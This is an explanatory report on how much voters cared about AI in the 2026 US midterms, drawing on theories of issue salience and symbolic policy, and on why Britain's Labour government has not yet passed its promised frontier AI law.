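# AI risk as an election issue: how much voters care, and what campaigns leave behind in law

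## What electoral salience is and how to tell a lasting policy from a gesture

Artificial intelligence entered electoral politics in the mid-2020s. Parties in Britain and the United States made promises about it in their 2024 programs, and by the US midterm elections of November 2026 candidates, AI companies and their critics were trying to influence how people voted on it. Some campaigns about AI concern electricity bills, jobs or the safety of children. Others concern catastrophic AI risk, meaning the risk of mass harm from very capable AI, through misuse or loss of human control. That risk comes mainly from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A government can pass a popular law on electricity prices without reducing catastrophic risk.

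Long before AI became an election issue, political scientists developed most of the ideas needed to study campaigns about it, through work on subjects like pollution, taxes and health insurance. They asked how much voters have to care about an issue before politicians act on it, and why only some of the resulting laws last.

### Concern, opinion and salience

Electoral salience is the weight an issue carries in a person's vote. It is different from concern about the issue or an opinion on what the government should do. A voter may fear AI, want the government to license it strictly, and still choose a candidate based on food prices.

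Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, sets out the standard model. Voters compare their own position on each issue with the candidate's. In simplified form, a voter's dissatisfaction with a candidate is

b₁|S₁ − Q₁| + b₂|S₂ − Q₂| + …

where S is the voter's position on an issue, Q is the candidate's, and b is the weight the voter gives that issue. The voter prefers the candidate with the lower total. Each voter's weights add up to 1, so one issue can gain weight only if another loses it.

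Suppose positions on each issue run from 0 to 10, and a voter gives the cost of living a weight of 0.50 and a rule requiring safety tests for AI a weight of 0.02. Candidate A agrees with the voter about the AI rule, and candidate B is 6 points away, which lowers the voter's rating of B by 0.12. On the cost of living, B agrees with the voter and A is 2 points away, which lowers the voter's rating of A by 1.00. If the candidates are level on everything else, the voter picks B despite wanting the AI rule that B opposes.

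Suppose 700 of 1,000 voters support the rule and 300 oppose it. If it would change the votes of 2% of supporters and 5% of opponents, a politician who backs it gains 14 votes and loses 15. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is plausible wherever a rule burdens a few people heavily and helps everyone else a little. American opinion on the environment shows the same gap between support and urgency. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* reviewed a decade of polls and found that pollution had largely disappeared from the "biggest problems" people named, while support for environmental protection held up.

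Salience is hard to measure. Researchers usually use the "most important problem" question, which asks people to name the one issue that matters most, either unprompted or from a list. Wlezien argues that the answers reflect both how much an issue matters to someone and how far conditions are from what that person wants. People who care deeply about peace may not name it in peacetime. An issue can also get fewer mentions simply because a recession led more people to name the economy. In American polls from 1973 to 2000, mentions of the economy rose when economic indicators worsened, and mentions of foreign affairs rose with dislike of Russia. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) found that asking about the most important "issue" instead of "problem" barely helps.

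Pollsters also can't rely on people's own ratings of an issue's importance. Niemi and Bartels, in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, tested such ratings in American election surveys from 1979 and 1980 and found that the issues people called more important did not influence their choices more. A high importance rating for AI is therefore weak evidence that it will change votes, and a low rank in a list of problems is weaker evidence of indifference than it seems.

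### How attention can reach law

The simplest way public opinion shapes policy is through politicians' fear of losing votes. Warren Miller and Donald Stokes's study of the US House, as summarized by MIT OpenCourseWare, found that members knew their districts' views on civil rights and that this knowledge strongly predicted how they voted. On foreign affairs, where the public knew less, members took guidance from the executive branch. Public opinion also constrains business lobbies. Mark Smith examined well over 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position and found, according to American Affairs, that the Chamber tended to lose unless the public was on its side.

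Politicians' beliefs about voters matter as much as voters' actual views. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2021) writes that voters can influence governments only when governments think voters are paying attention. A well-publicized defeat could therefore change how legislators behave even if the issue blamed for it changed few votes.

Parties also compete for issues. Issue ownership is voters' standing belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. A party that owns an issue gains when the campaign turns to it, so it has reason to keep raising the subject and to deliver enough to protect its reputation. New issues have no owner, which makes them attractive to politicians in electoral trouble. In *Congress* (1974), a study of how the wish for reelection shapes legislators' work, David Mayhew gives the example of Senator Warren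 Magnuson, who took up consumer protection after a surprisingly narrow win in 1962. Senator Ernest Hollings, whose base in South Carolina was shaky, launched hunger as an issue in 1969. Joseph McCarthy chose Communism as his issue after a similar search, so a politician's adoption of a new issue does not guarantee good policy.

A crisis or a lopsided election can also open a brief chance to legislate. Eric Patashnik and Julian Zelizer write in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013) that the Democratic landslide of 1964 made the passage of Medicare, public health insurance for older Americans, virtually inevitable. Auditors' conflicts of interest were a dull technical subject until the scandal over the collapse of the energy company Enron. The accounting industry's usual methods of influence then essentially stopped working, according to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of Culpepper's work.

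### How attention can fail to produce policy

Voters can see a statement more easily than a result. Mayhew distinguishes position taking, in which legislators publicly announce a judgment, from credit claiming, in which they try to convince people that they personally made the government do something desirable. Credit claiming works for a dam, because one member could plausibly have obtained it. It works badly for large national matters, because hundreds of others also voted for the bill and ordinary voters cannot easily check who did the work. On such matters, politicians promote their positions instead. Mayhew quotes a House member who was proud of having sponsored an act, realized that audiences were not taking this in, and began to stress support for the act instead.

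Two studies from the Center for Effective Lawmaking, an American research group, indicate that voters learn little from politicians' claims of credit. *Credit Claiming* (2025) compared lawmakers one standard deviation above and below the average in how often they claim credit, and found that their expected effectiveness differed by only about 0.3 on a ten-point scale. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025) found that people believe such claims and respond well to them, but that few notice them. Preventing an AI catastrophe is especially hard to claim credit for because nobody can point to a disaster that did not happen, whereas a politician who stops an unpopular data center has a much more tangible result to show.

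Passing a law may also end the pressure for an effective one. The political scientist Murray Edelman, in *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), distinguished people's interest in tangible resources from their interest in symbols that a threat is under control. Small organized groups pursue the resources and read the details, while a large, anxious public often settles for the symbol. Edelman's 1964 book *The Symbolic Uses of Politics*, quoted by the economist Arnold Kling in Econlib's *a must read* (2010), adds that the provisions of a law that least affect resources get the most publicity. Edelman's *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* (1973) gives the example of pollution laws, which reassured people who feared ecological catastrophe, although it was usually far from clear that the laws came with the money or the will to enforce them against influential polluters. Such symbols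 don't require lying, and Edelman thought the most powerful ones came from people who believed in them.

A symbolic policy is a measure that shows concern but binds no one, or has no one to enforce it. The label is easy to overuse, because a cynical enough observer can apply it to anything. Kling applied it to Elizabeth Warren's role in the new US consumer finance agency. A reader of the Econlib essay objected that if Warren was only a symbol, financial companies had no reason to fight her. Another reader wondered whether the fight was also for show. The objection still suggests a rough check, which is whether companies spend heavily to stop a measure. They seldom do so if they expect it to cost them nothing, though they may oppose a weak law for fear that a stricter one will follow.

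Public attention to a problem fades even when it is sincere. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages. At first, experts may be alarmed while the public is not. A dramatic event then alarms the public, who are also confident that the government can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, people learn what a fix would cost and how many of them benefit from the existing arrangements. Interest then declines as some people become discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and a newer issue takes over. In the last stage, the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals. Reformers who want to use the alarm therefore have to act before the public learns what a fix would cost.

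Downs thought only some problems went through this cycle, typically those that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and do not excite the public for long. Catastrophic AI risk fits this description fairly well, since most people do not suffer from it in daily life and many benefit from AI. A run of serious incidents could hold the public's interest for longer.

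Division along party lines is another obstacle. A policy that once had some Republican support can become hard for Republicans to back once it is seen as Democratic, Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. If one party passes the law alone, the other may repeal it later. Patashnik cited research by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead showing that a law backed by the whole majority party is more likely to face repeal than one backed by half of each party, whatever the total vote. Issue ownership therefore gives one party a reason to act but also gives the other a reason to undo the result.

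The evidence on this point is mixed. Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, whose work Patashnik and Zelizer review, found that laws passed when one party controlled the government were more likely to keep their original form than laws passed under divided control. Both findings can be true, because a party with full control can write a more coherent law, while a party has less reason to repeal a law that some of its own members voted for.

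### Rules made out of public view

Governments write many complex rules with hardly anyone watching, which favors business. *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), the closing chapter of Culpepper's book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." There is still a case for making rules with little public attention, because experts can work through the details without slogans and no party has staked its identity on the outcome.

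In *Quiet politics*, Culpepper compared the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. In all four countries, the managers of large firms got the rules they wanted, often against substantial political opposition. Managers had strong lobbies, and both legislators and reporters deferred to their expertise. In 1997 a Dutch committee chaired by a former chief executive set out to write a voluntary code of good corporate governance. Listed companies, pension funds and the stock exchange had seats on it, but unions did not. Companies essentially ignored its forty recommendations. Scholars of corporate finance treat the episode as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but managers kept their defenses against hostile takeovers, which was mainly what they had wanted.

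Culpepper notes that powerful Danish unions also gain from quiet, using the same methods as businesses. He also found that the populist politics of the 2010s divided business and weakened deference to experts but did not end private bargains between governments and firms. Deference to experts may be a bigger problem in AI than in corporate governance, because the companies that build frontier models hold much of the knowledge about them.

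Edelman would have doubted that publicity fixes this. On his account, insiders keep the substance even while the public watches, because the public is watching the wrong provisions. Culpepper in effect replies that high salience gives journalists and politicians a reason to learn more. Once enough people care, a business reporter benefits from mastering the technical details. The disagreement is over whether attention reaches a bill's definitions, thresholds and penalties or stops at its name.

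### Why some laws last

A durable policy is a binding measure that has enforcement and funding and survives a change of government. Downs thought that institutions founded at the height of public interest almost always persist and often do some good. Later research is less encouraging. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that programs are most vulnerable in their first decade and that about 15% of them end within twenty years. Patashnik and Zelizer point out that later governments can undermine a program without repealing it, if they deny it resources or pass new policies that leave the old law without effect.

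Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) opens with the US Tax Reform Act of 1986, which abolished or cut dozens of tax breaks for companies and wealthy investors and used the money to lower rates for millions of people. Over the next twenty years, politicians of both parties added new breaks. Patashnik traces such reversals to a "commitment problem", meaning that a government cannot bind its successors or even its own future decisions. The groups that lost in 1986 had strong reason to try to win back their breaks, while the broad public that gained took little notice.

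Laws that last tend to change who has a stake in them. People come to depend on the benefits, firms make investments that would lose their value if the law were repealed, and opponents split or weaken. Medicare gave older Americans a visible benefit that they would mobilize to defend. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, had a harder start, partly because some of its main benefits took three or four years to arrive, as Patashnik noted in his interview with the Niskanen Center. It survived a decade of Republican attacks but lost its requirement to buy insurance and several of its main cost controls.

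A policy's popularity when it passes is a poor guide to whether it will last. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that organized supporters matter more in the long run, and that a policy is likely to run into trouble if it spreads its benefits thinly and imposes large, early losses on particular groups. Public health regulation has this problem because people rarely notice the infections it prevents. A law against catastrophic AI risk would have the same problem, so to last it would probably need defenders with a direct interest in it, such as professional auditors, or companies that have already paid to comply and do not want their rivals excused.

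### Five questions for judging a measure

*Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (Patashnik and Weaver, 2020) gives a checklist of warning signs that a policy may not last. A shorter checklist, based on the research above, also covers symbolic policy.

1. **Does it bind anyone?** Pledges and voluntary codes do not, however many companies sign them. The Dutch governance code fails here.

2. **Who enforces it, and with what money?** Edelman's pollution laws looked binding on paper. An enforceable measure needs an agency or court with the power to act, penalties large enough to matter, and staff who can tell whether a company is complying.

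3. **Who would fight to keep it?** Majority support in a poll is not enough. The answer should name groups that would notice a repeal bill or a budget cut and could make politicians pay for it.

4. **Has it survived a change of government?** For a recent law the honest answer is often that nobody knows yet, which is different from failure. Survival on the statute book counts for little if the new government has stopped enforcing the law.

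5. **Does it address the risk that candidates campaigned on?** A data center moratorium, a temporary ban on building or approving data centers, can be binding and well enforced, with determined defenders among the neighbors. If the campaign was about electricity bills or noise, the measure may be a fair answer to it. If the campaign was about people losing control of very capable AI, a pause on construction in one county leaves companies free to train the same models elsewhere.

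## How much AI mattered to voters in 2026

In October 2026, NBC News found that 3% of American voters considered AI data centers the most important issue facing the country. On November 3, a majority told exit pollsters that AI data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported both figures the next day and concluded that this had been a data center election after all. A week later, the founder of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, ranked AI last among the things that drove votes, at 1%.

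These results conflict less than they seem to, because the pollsters asked different kinds of questions, and not all about the same thing.

### Why the polls seem to disagree

NBC's October question allowed only one answer, so a voter who ranked data centers a close second to the cost of living counted the same as one who had never thought about them. The exit pollsters asked how much of a factor data centers were, and a voter can have several major factors. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), CBS News' report on its exit polls, can therefore consistently call data centers a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. Both NBC and the exit pollsters asked about "AI data centers", so neither result measures how much people cared about AI itself.

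Cygnal's 1% figure was for AI. The firm's founder, Brent Buchanan, called AI "literally the bottom option" during a Newsweek webinar on November 10, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Mills gives no sample size or question wording, so the gap between that 1% and NBC's 3% should not carry much weight. Voters angry that a data center might raise their bills could also have chosen the cost of living instead of AI from Cygnal's list.

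The form of the question seems to affect the results more than whether it says "AI" or "data centers". In July, a voter poll published by the news company Puck (2026) asked voters to choose the most important issue facing the country, and then the second most important, from a list of 16 that included "Artificial intelligence". Only 2% chose AI first and another 2% chose it second, while 45% chose the cost of living first or second. So when voters could pick only one issue, AI and AI data centers each got between 1% and 3%.

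The list of options also makes a large difference. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026) asked US adults which one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about, and gave only half of them a list to choose from. Among the 1,793 people without a list, 2% named technology or AI (about 36 people before weighting), 27% named something economic, and 27% did not know or gave no answer. The 1,761 people with a list could choose the economy, immigration, foreign policy, healthcare, education or "other". In that group, 47% chose the economy and 19% chose healthcare, compared with 4% who named healthcare without a list. AI was not on the list and does not appear in that group's results.

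More people name AI as a priority when they can choose several. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reported a September survey by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, in which 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority. That share had more than doubled since December but was still far below the shares for the cost of living and jobs.

| Poll | Subject | What people had to do | Result |
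|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, October, from Reason | AI data centers | Name the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Exit poll, November, from CBS News | AI data centers | Say how much of a factor it was in their vote | Over half: major factor |
| Cygnal, after the election, from Mills | AI | Say what drove their vote | 1% |
| Puck, July | AI | Choose the most important issue from a list of 16 | 2% |
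| Pew Research Center, July | Technology or AI | Name one issue for candidates to discuss, without a list | 2% |
| Navigator Research, September, from Boudreau | AI | Name policy priorities | 16% |

### High concern and low rank

In a July survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 49% of adults said they were "very concerned" about the role of AI in the economy, but only 2% named technology or AI as the issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. More adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy than about people being unable to find work (44%), and slightly fewer than about electricity prices (54%).

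Part of the explanation is Wlezien's point that answers to the "most important problem" question mix an issue's importance with how bad things seem at present. As a rough illustration, suppose people score each issue from 0 to 10 on both counts and name the one with the highest product. One voter gives AI 9 for importance but only 2 for how bad things are now, because the disaster this voter fears has not happened, so AI's product is 18. Grocery prices get 6 for importance and 7 for how bad things are now, so their product is 42. The voter names prices as the most important problem, even though AI matters more to this voter.

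Higher prices may also have been enough to lead some people who would have named AI in January to name the cost of living in July instead. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were very concerned about gasoline prices rose from 34% to 56% over the same period.

Wlezien's objection is a reason to distrust small changes in these figures and not to read 2% as the share of people who care about AI. It does not show that AI was a leading issue.

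### Where AI stood in the national rankings

Many issue rankings don't show how AI compares with other issues because the pollster didn't ask about it. In April, Pew, a nonpartisan organization funded mainly by the Pew Charitable Trusts, surveyed 5,103 adults about 13 national problems that did not include AI. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Gracia and Shepard, 2026) reported that 74% called the role of money in politics a very big problem and 73% said the same of healthcare affordability. Unemployment and domestic terrorism came last, at 36% each.

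Pew found in October that 84% of registered voters considered the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). Gallup had voters rate 11 issues, according to Targeted News Service. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported on October 29 that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest. Half of registered voters called the economy "extremely important", and half said the same of healthcare. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) listed immigration and crime among the other leading concerns. AI was not among the leading issues in either account.

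Respondents to a survey by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The same article cites a separate poll in which 72% opposed an AI data center in their community. People can oppose a local data center and still care more about living costs when choosing a member of Congress.

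Political professionals had expected AI to rank low. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff in April about which issues would matter most to voters in November. Each staffer could name three. Inflation and the cost of living was chosen by 93%, and "artificial intelligence/data centers" by 6%, with almost no difference between Democratic and Republican offices. If Culpepper is right that governments respond when they believe voters are paying attention, what staff believe about voters is worth tracking separately from public opinion. That belief may well have changed in November, when voters sided against developers on almost every local ballot measure on data centers.

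### How many votes a small group can move

An issue that few voters put first can still decide a close race. Suppose 100,000 people vote and 3% of them choose a candidate based only on data centers. If those 3,000 voters split 70 to 30, one candidate gains a net 1,200 votes, which moves the overall margin by 1.2 percentage points. An even split would add nothing to either candidate's lead.

The result depends on how those people would have voted otherwise. If they would have split 65 to 35 for the same party had nobody mentioned data centers, the issue moved the overall margin by only 0.3 points. Polls that count single-issue voters without measuring how they would have voted anyway tend to exaggerate their effect.

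Voters who treat the issue as one factor among many could matter more than the 3%. If half the electorate treats it that way, and it makes one in fifty of them switch candidates in the same direction, then 1% of all voters switch. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 2 points.

The exit poll cannot show whether anything like this happened. It relied on voters' own judgments of how much an issue influenced their vote, and Niemi and Bartels's findings are a reason to distrust such judgments. A voter who had already decided to vote against the Republicans could sincerely call data centers a major factor, along with prices, corruption and the war.

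### Did data centers help the Democrats?

Most voters who opposed a local data center backed Democratic candidates, according to CBS News, but this is weak evidence that the issue affected their votes. Big majorities of all voters opposed one, so opponents would have looked much like the electorate, which favored Democrats anyway. Most Republicans in the exit polls also opposed a data center in their area, and they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. For these voters, opposition to data centers seldom outweighed party.

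Climate Power, an advocacy group with an interest in the result, released a Hart Research exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). That advantage gives the party a reason to talk about the issue, but it does not show how many people changed their vote.

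Newsweek had scored every member of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster, and its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counted 13 boosters among the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it went online. This count doesn't show whether supporting AI hurt them, because the article doesn't give the share of boosters among Republicans who held similar seats and won. If most Republicans in competitive districts were boosters, most of the losers would have been boosters even if no voter knew or cared about their views on AI.

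Christian Britschgi, who made the case for a "data center election" in Reason, conceded that it would be silly to credit such a lopsided result to one issue. One party gained heavily almost everywhere in this wave election, so the effect of any single issue is hard to isolate. President Trump was a much more obvious cause. According to *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026), 42% of registered voters in July thought of their vote for Congress as a vote against Trump, and 22% as a vote for him. Among Democrats and people who leaned Democratic, 81% saw it as a vote against him.

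Britschgi still thought data centers had mattered, for two reasons. Practically nobody would have named them as the top issue in 2024, so 3% was a sharp rise. And the voters who named the cost of living were partly talking about data centers, because electricity prices were the main complaint against them. The political data analyst Alex Lundry drew nearly the opposite conclusion from much the same overlap. In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) reviewed three Election Day voter surveys and 145 polls on data centers from 2026, and called the 2026 election an affordability election in which data centers were the part voters could see.

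The two accounts disagree more about how to label votes than about voters themselves. If someone votes against a candidate over an electricity bill that they blame on a data center, both analysts can count that vote as evidence for their account. But the label matters for what a new government does next, because a rule that made data center owners pay the full cost of their power might satisfy Lundry's voters without regulating AI.

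Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Britschgi suggested that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out. In Wlezien's model, an issue on which both candidates take the same position adds equally to a voter's dissatisfaction with each, so it does not affect the voter's choice, however much weight the voter gives it. If both candidates opposed data centers, the issue could have had little effect on the result even if voters felt strongly about it, so the advertising data alone cannot show how much they cared.

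A survey experiment could measure how candidates' positions on AI affect votes better than exit polls can. Researchers would show people pairs of invented candidates and randomly vary each candidate's party, economic program and position on AI. If candidates who supported mandatory safety tests won more support on average, that position must have caused the difference, because everything else varied at random. The effect would probably be larger than in a real campaign, where many voters never learn a candidate's position on AI. Even so, an experiment that separately varied positions on data centers, jobs and loss of control would show which of these issues changes voters' choices, which exit polls don't establish.

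### Which worries about AI voters hold

In an NBC News survey of more than 7,000 adults, 70% said they were more worried than excited about AI, according to KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026). That answer could come from a parent, a programmer, someone with a high electricity bill or someone who expects AI to escape human control, and their worries call for different laws.

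Worries about electricity, water and the environment are the ones most closely tied to data centers. In a May Gallup survey reported by Newsweek, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community. Navigator's respondents worried about energy and water use, and most wanted construction to slow down or stop. Americans also grew more concerned about AI's environmental impact over the year to September, according to a poll by AP-NORC and the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, reported in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

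Electricity prices may not fully explain the opposition to local data centers, which Boudreau reported had jumped between December and September. From January to July, the share of Americans who were very concerned about electricity prices rose only from 51% to 54% in Pew's surveys. People may have started to blame data centers for bills that already worried them, or they may have disliked data centers for other reasons too.

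Focus groups offer some support for the second possibility. Buchanan heard participants describe data centers as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the buildings would be used to spy on them. Telling them that data centers run services such as Netflix and GPS navigation did not help much, since those already seemed to work well enough. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the same webinar, argued that wider anxieties about AI shaped how people saw the buildings, but he did not think their objections about bills and water were irrational.

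People judge AI and data centers differently. In Navigator's survey, views of data centers were overwhelmingly unfavorable, while views of AI were mixed, though much less favorable than in December. A majority of respondents reported using AI at least once a day. A vote against a data center is therefore poor evidence that the voter wants limits on AI models.

*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of US workers in September worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Concern about unemployment in general rose mostly among Democrats. In Pew's April survey, 47% of Democrats called unemployment a very big problem, up from 27% in early 2025, while the share of Republicans rose from 21% to 25%. Democrats also took a darker view of other economic problems once Trump was back in office, so not all of the increase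 can be attributed to AI.

Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who feared for careers they had just begun. Some worried about taking on debt to learn a skill that AI would soon make worthless. Mamo admitted that there were no strong answers yet to what policymakers could do for them. He mentioned training and possible rules on AI-related layoffs, but said such rules would be hard to enforce because it is hard to tell when automation caused a job loss.

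Distrust of technology companies appeared even in the Cygnal poll in which AI ranked last. According to Buchanan, when respondents considered which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, they placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Persily traced this distrust partly to social media and partly to AI executives' own warnings about job losses and other dangers. These voters would probably welcome strict rules for AI companies, but few had made such rules a condition of their vote.

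Mamo thought much of the anger came from a feeling that the world was changing faster and slipping out of people's control, rather than from any specific use of AI. That complaint, about work, money and power, is much broader than the fear that humans will lose control of AI, though the two sound a little alike. A politician could respond to the complaint without any policy on advanced AI.

When child safety came up at the webinar as a place to start legislating, Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, said he understood the idea but feared there was too little time to go issue by issue. He wanted product liability rules and a federal agency able to evaluate AI systems before their release, but a law that protects children from harmful chatbots might include neither.

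**Catastrophic risk.** Pew's July survey puts a rough ceiling on how many people put catastrophic AI risk first, though none of the questions in the table above separates it from other worries about AI. In that survey, 2% named technology or AI as the one issue they wanted candidates to discuss, including people concerned about jobs, data centers, children or anything else. The share thinking mainly of extinction or loss of control was presumably smaller. Many more people may believe the risk is serious, since the question measured only what they most wanted to hear about.

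Persily, an expert, raised existential risk at the webinar. He said existing liability law could deal with some specific harms from AI but would be inadequate for a threat to humanity's survival, and he pointed to pre-release testing and incident reporting as further safeguards. Politicians who want such rules can fairly cite public worry about AI, but they would overreach by claiming voters had elected them to prevent a catastrophe.

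### An issue without an owner

Neither party had won the public's confidence on AI by the summer of 2026. Daniller and colleagues found that 23% of adults agreed with the Republicans on AI policy, 22% agreed with the Democrats and 51% agreed with neither. On the other 11 subjects in the survey, the share who agreed with neither party ranged from 21% to 33%. In September, Navigator found that many Americans trusted neither party to handle AI and data centers.

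The Democrats' 21-point lead in the Hart poll does not necessarily mean that this had changed by November. Hart asked battleground voters about data centers, while Pew had asked all adults about AI policy in general. Voters could come to trust a party on data centers, which are tied to energy prices and the environment, while that party still had no reputation on the safety of AI models.

In Congress, the parties disagreed most about data centers. On Newsweek's scale from 1 for skeptics to 5 for boosters, Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97. The party averages were close on the other four subjects, which were safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security. Yet voters of both parties largely agreed in opposing data centers near their homes.

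## Two party promises of 2024: Labour's binding rules and the Republican repeal

In the summer of 2024, Britain's Labour Party and the US Republican Party made opposite promises about AI. Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted by Computer Weekly. The Republican platform said, "We will repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation". Both parties won, and Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. By December 2026, Labour had governed for 29 months without introducing a bill to regulate those AI companies.

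AI was a minor subject in both campaigns. Fortune (2024) wrote in July that AI had become a popular topic of discussion but was not a top concern for American voters. Grant points out in *Trump Will Champion AI as Top Economic Priority* that the Republicans put their promise in the platform's chapter on the economy. Labour put its promise in the same sentence as a ban on sexually explicit deepfakes. Neither party would have lost many votes by breaking its AI promise, so what happened next depended mostly on other pressures.

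### What Labour had in mind

The manifesto did not explain the rules, but Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman before the election, had described some of them. Companies would have to report plans to train models above a certain level of capability, test them under independent oversight and keep them secure. In February 2024 Kyle promised a statutory code requiring companies to share test data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* describes the idea as giving legal force to the companies' existing voluntary commitments.

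This was a narrow plan aimed at frontier AI, and much of it would have held companies to commitments they had already made. Kyle also accused the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, of falling behind the United States and the European Union, which were moving ahead with real safeguards. The main American safeguard was the order that the Republicans would soon promise to repeal.

### Two years without a bill

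At the start of each session of Parliament, the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws in the King's Speech. In July 2024, the King said the government would seek suitable legislation to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. He did not announce a specific AI bill, and the law firm Bird & Bird found nothing in the speech or its briefing notes about what the requirements would be.

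The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the new Trump administration and because they feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year. Kyle, now technology secretary, wanted a larger bill that would also cover AI companies' use of copyrighted work. That tied a fairly narrow safety measure to a bitter dispute between technology companies and the creative industries.

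A second King's Speech opened the 2026–27 session, but the government still had no dedicated AI bill by the end of November 2026. Labour had changed prime ministers in July, when Andy Burnham took office in the same Parliament and so inherited the manifesto. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote the week he took office that he would have to balance domestic priorities against a more difficult geopolitical environment. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

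Two parliamentary committees, both with Labour chairs, added to the pressure that autumn. On September 14, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for legislation covering the whole AI supply chain and a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. The committee's full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), deals largely with discrimination, privacy and access to redress. A bill like that would be much broader than Labour's promise, and it could become law without doing much about catastrophic AI risk. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government replied on November 20 by emphasizing the role of existing specialist regulators.

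The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) came closer to what Kyle had proposed. It was published on November 18 and identified ten gaps in British policy. One was that the government had no statutory power to obtain access to models. Others concerned evidence of safety before release, mandatory incident reporting, the power to stop a dangerous system, and controls on how companies use models internally.

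### The Manchester Compact

Burnham gave the government's new position on November 30, in evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. Byrne (2026) provides a transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute also wrote that it remained highly uncertain about this.

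Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact:

- People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong, and to intervene.
- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks, perhaps from inside the companies.
- AI should serve good purposes, and developers should keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

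Several of these ideas resemble the rules Kyle had proposed for Britain, but Burnham wanted other countries to agree on them first. He hopes to secure the compact at the November 2027 summit of the G20, a group of major economies whose presidency Britain takes over that year. Asked about an AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come before further national legislation, Business Quarter reported. The government has set no timetable for a bill.

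There is a reasonable case for this order. The leading AI companies are mostly American or Chinese, and Britain depends on access to their models, which regulation might delay. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain the 7%. The EU does have one, and its higher figure is consistent with the law causing some additional releases to be delayed or withheld, but the two markets differ in other ways.

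But the compact could easily fail. G20 declarations are not legally binding and normally require every member's agreement. In September, Burnham told the United Nations that Britain wanted a single set of global standards, hours after Trump had promised there to resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence" (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). As of September 22, Britain had also not signed an existing Finnish-led declaration calling for human control of AI (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*).

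Even a successful compact would leave little time to keep the manifesto promise. Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029, about 21 months after the planned summit. In that time, the government would have to write a bill, pass it and staff a regulator to enforce it. Burnham acknowledged that governments might need to start introducing safeguards before the summit, and the compact does not prevent Britain from legislating sooner.

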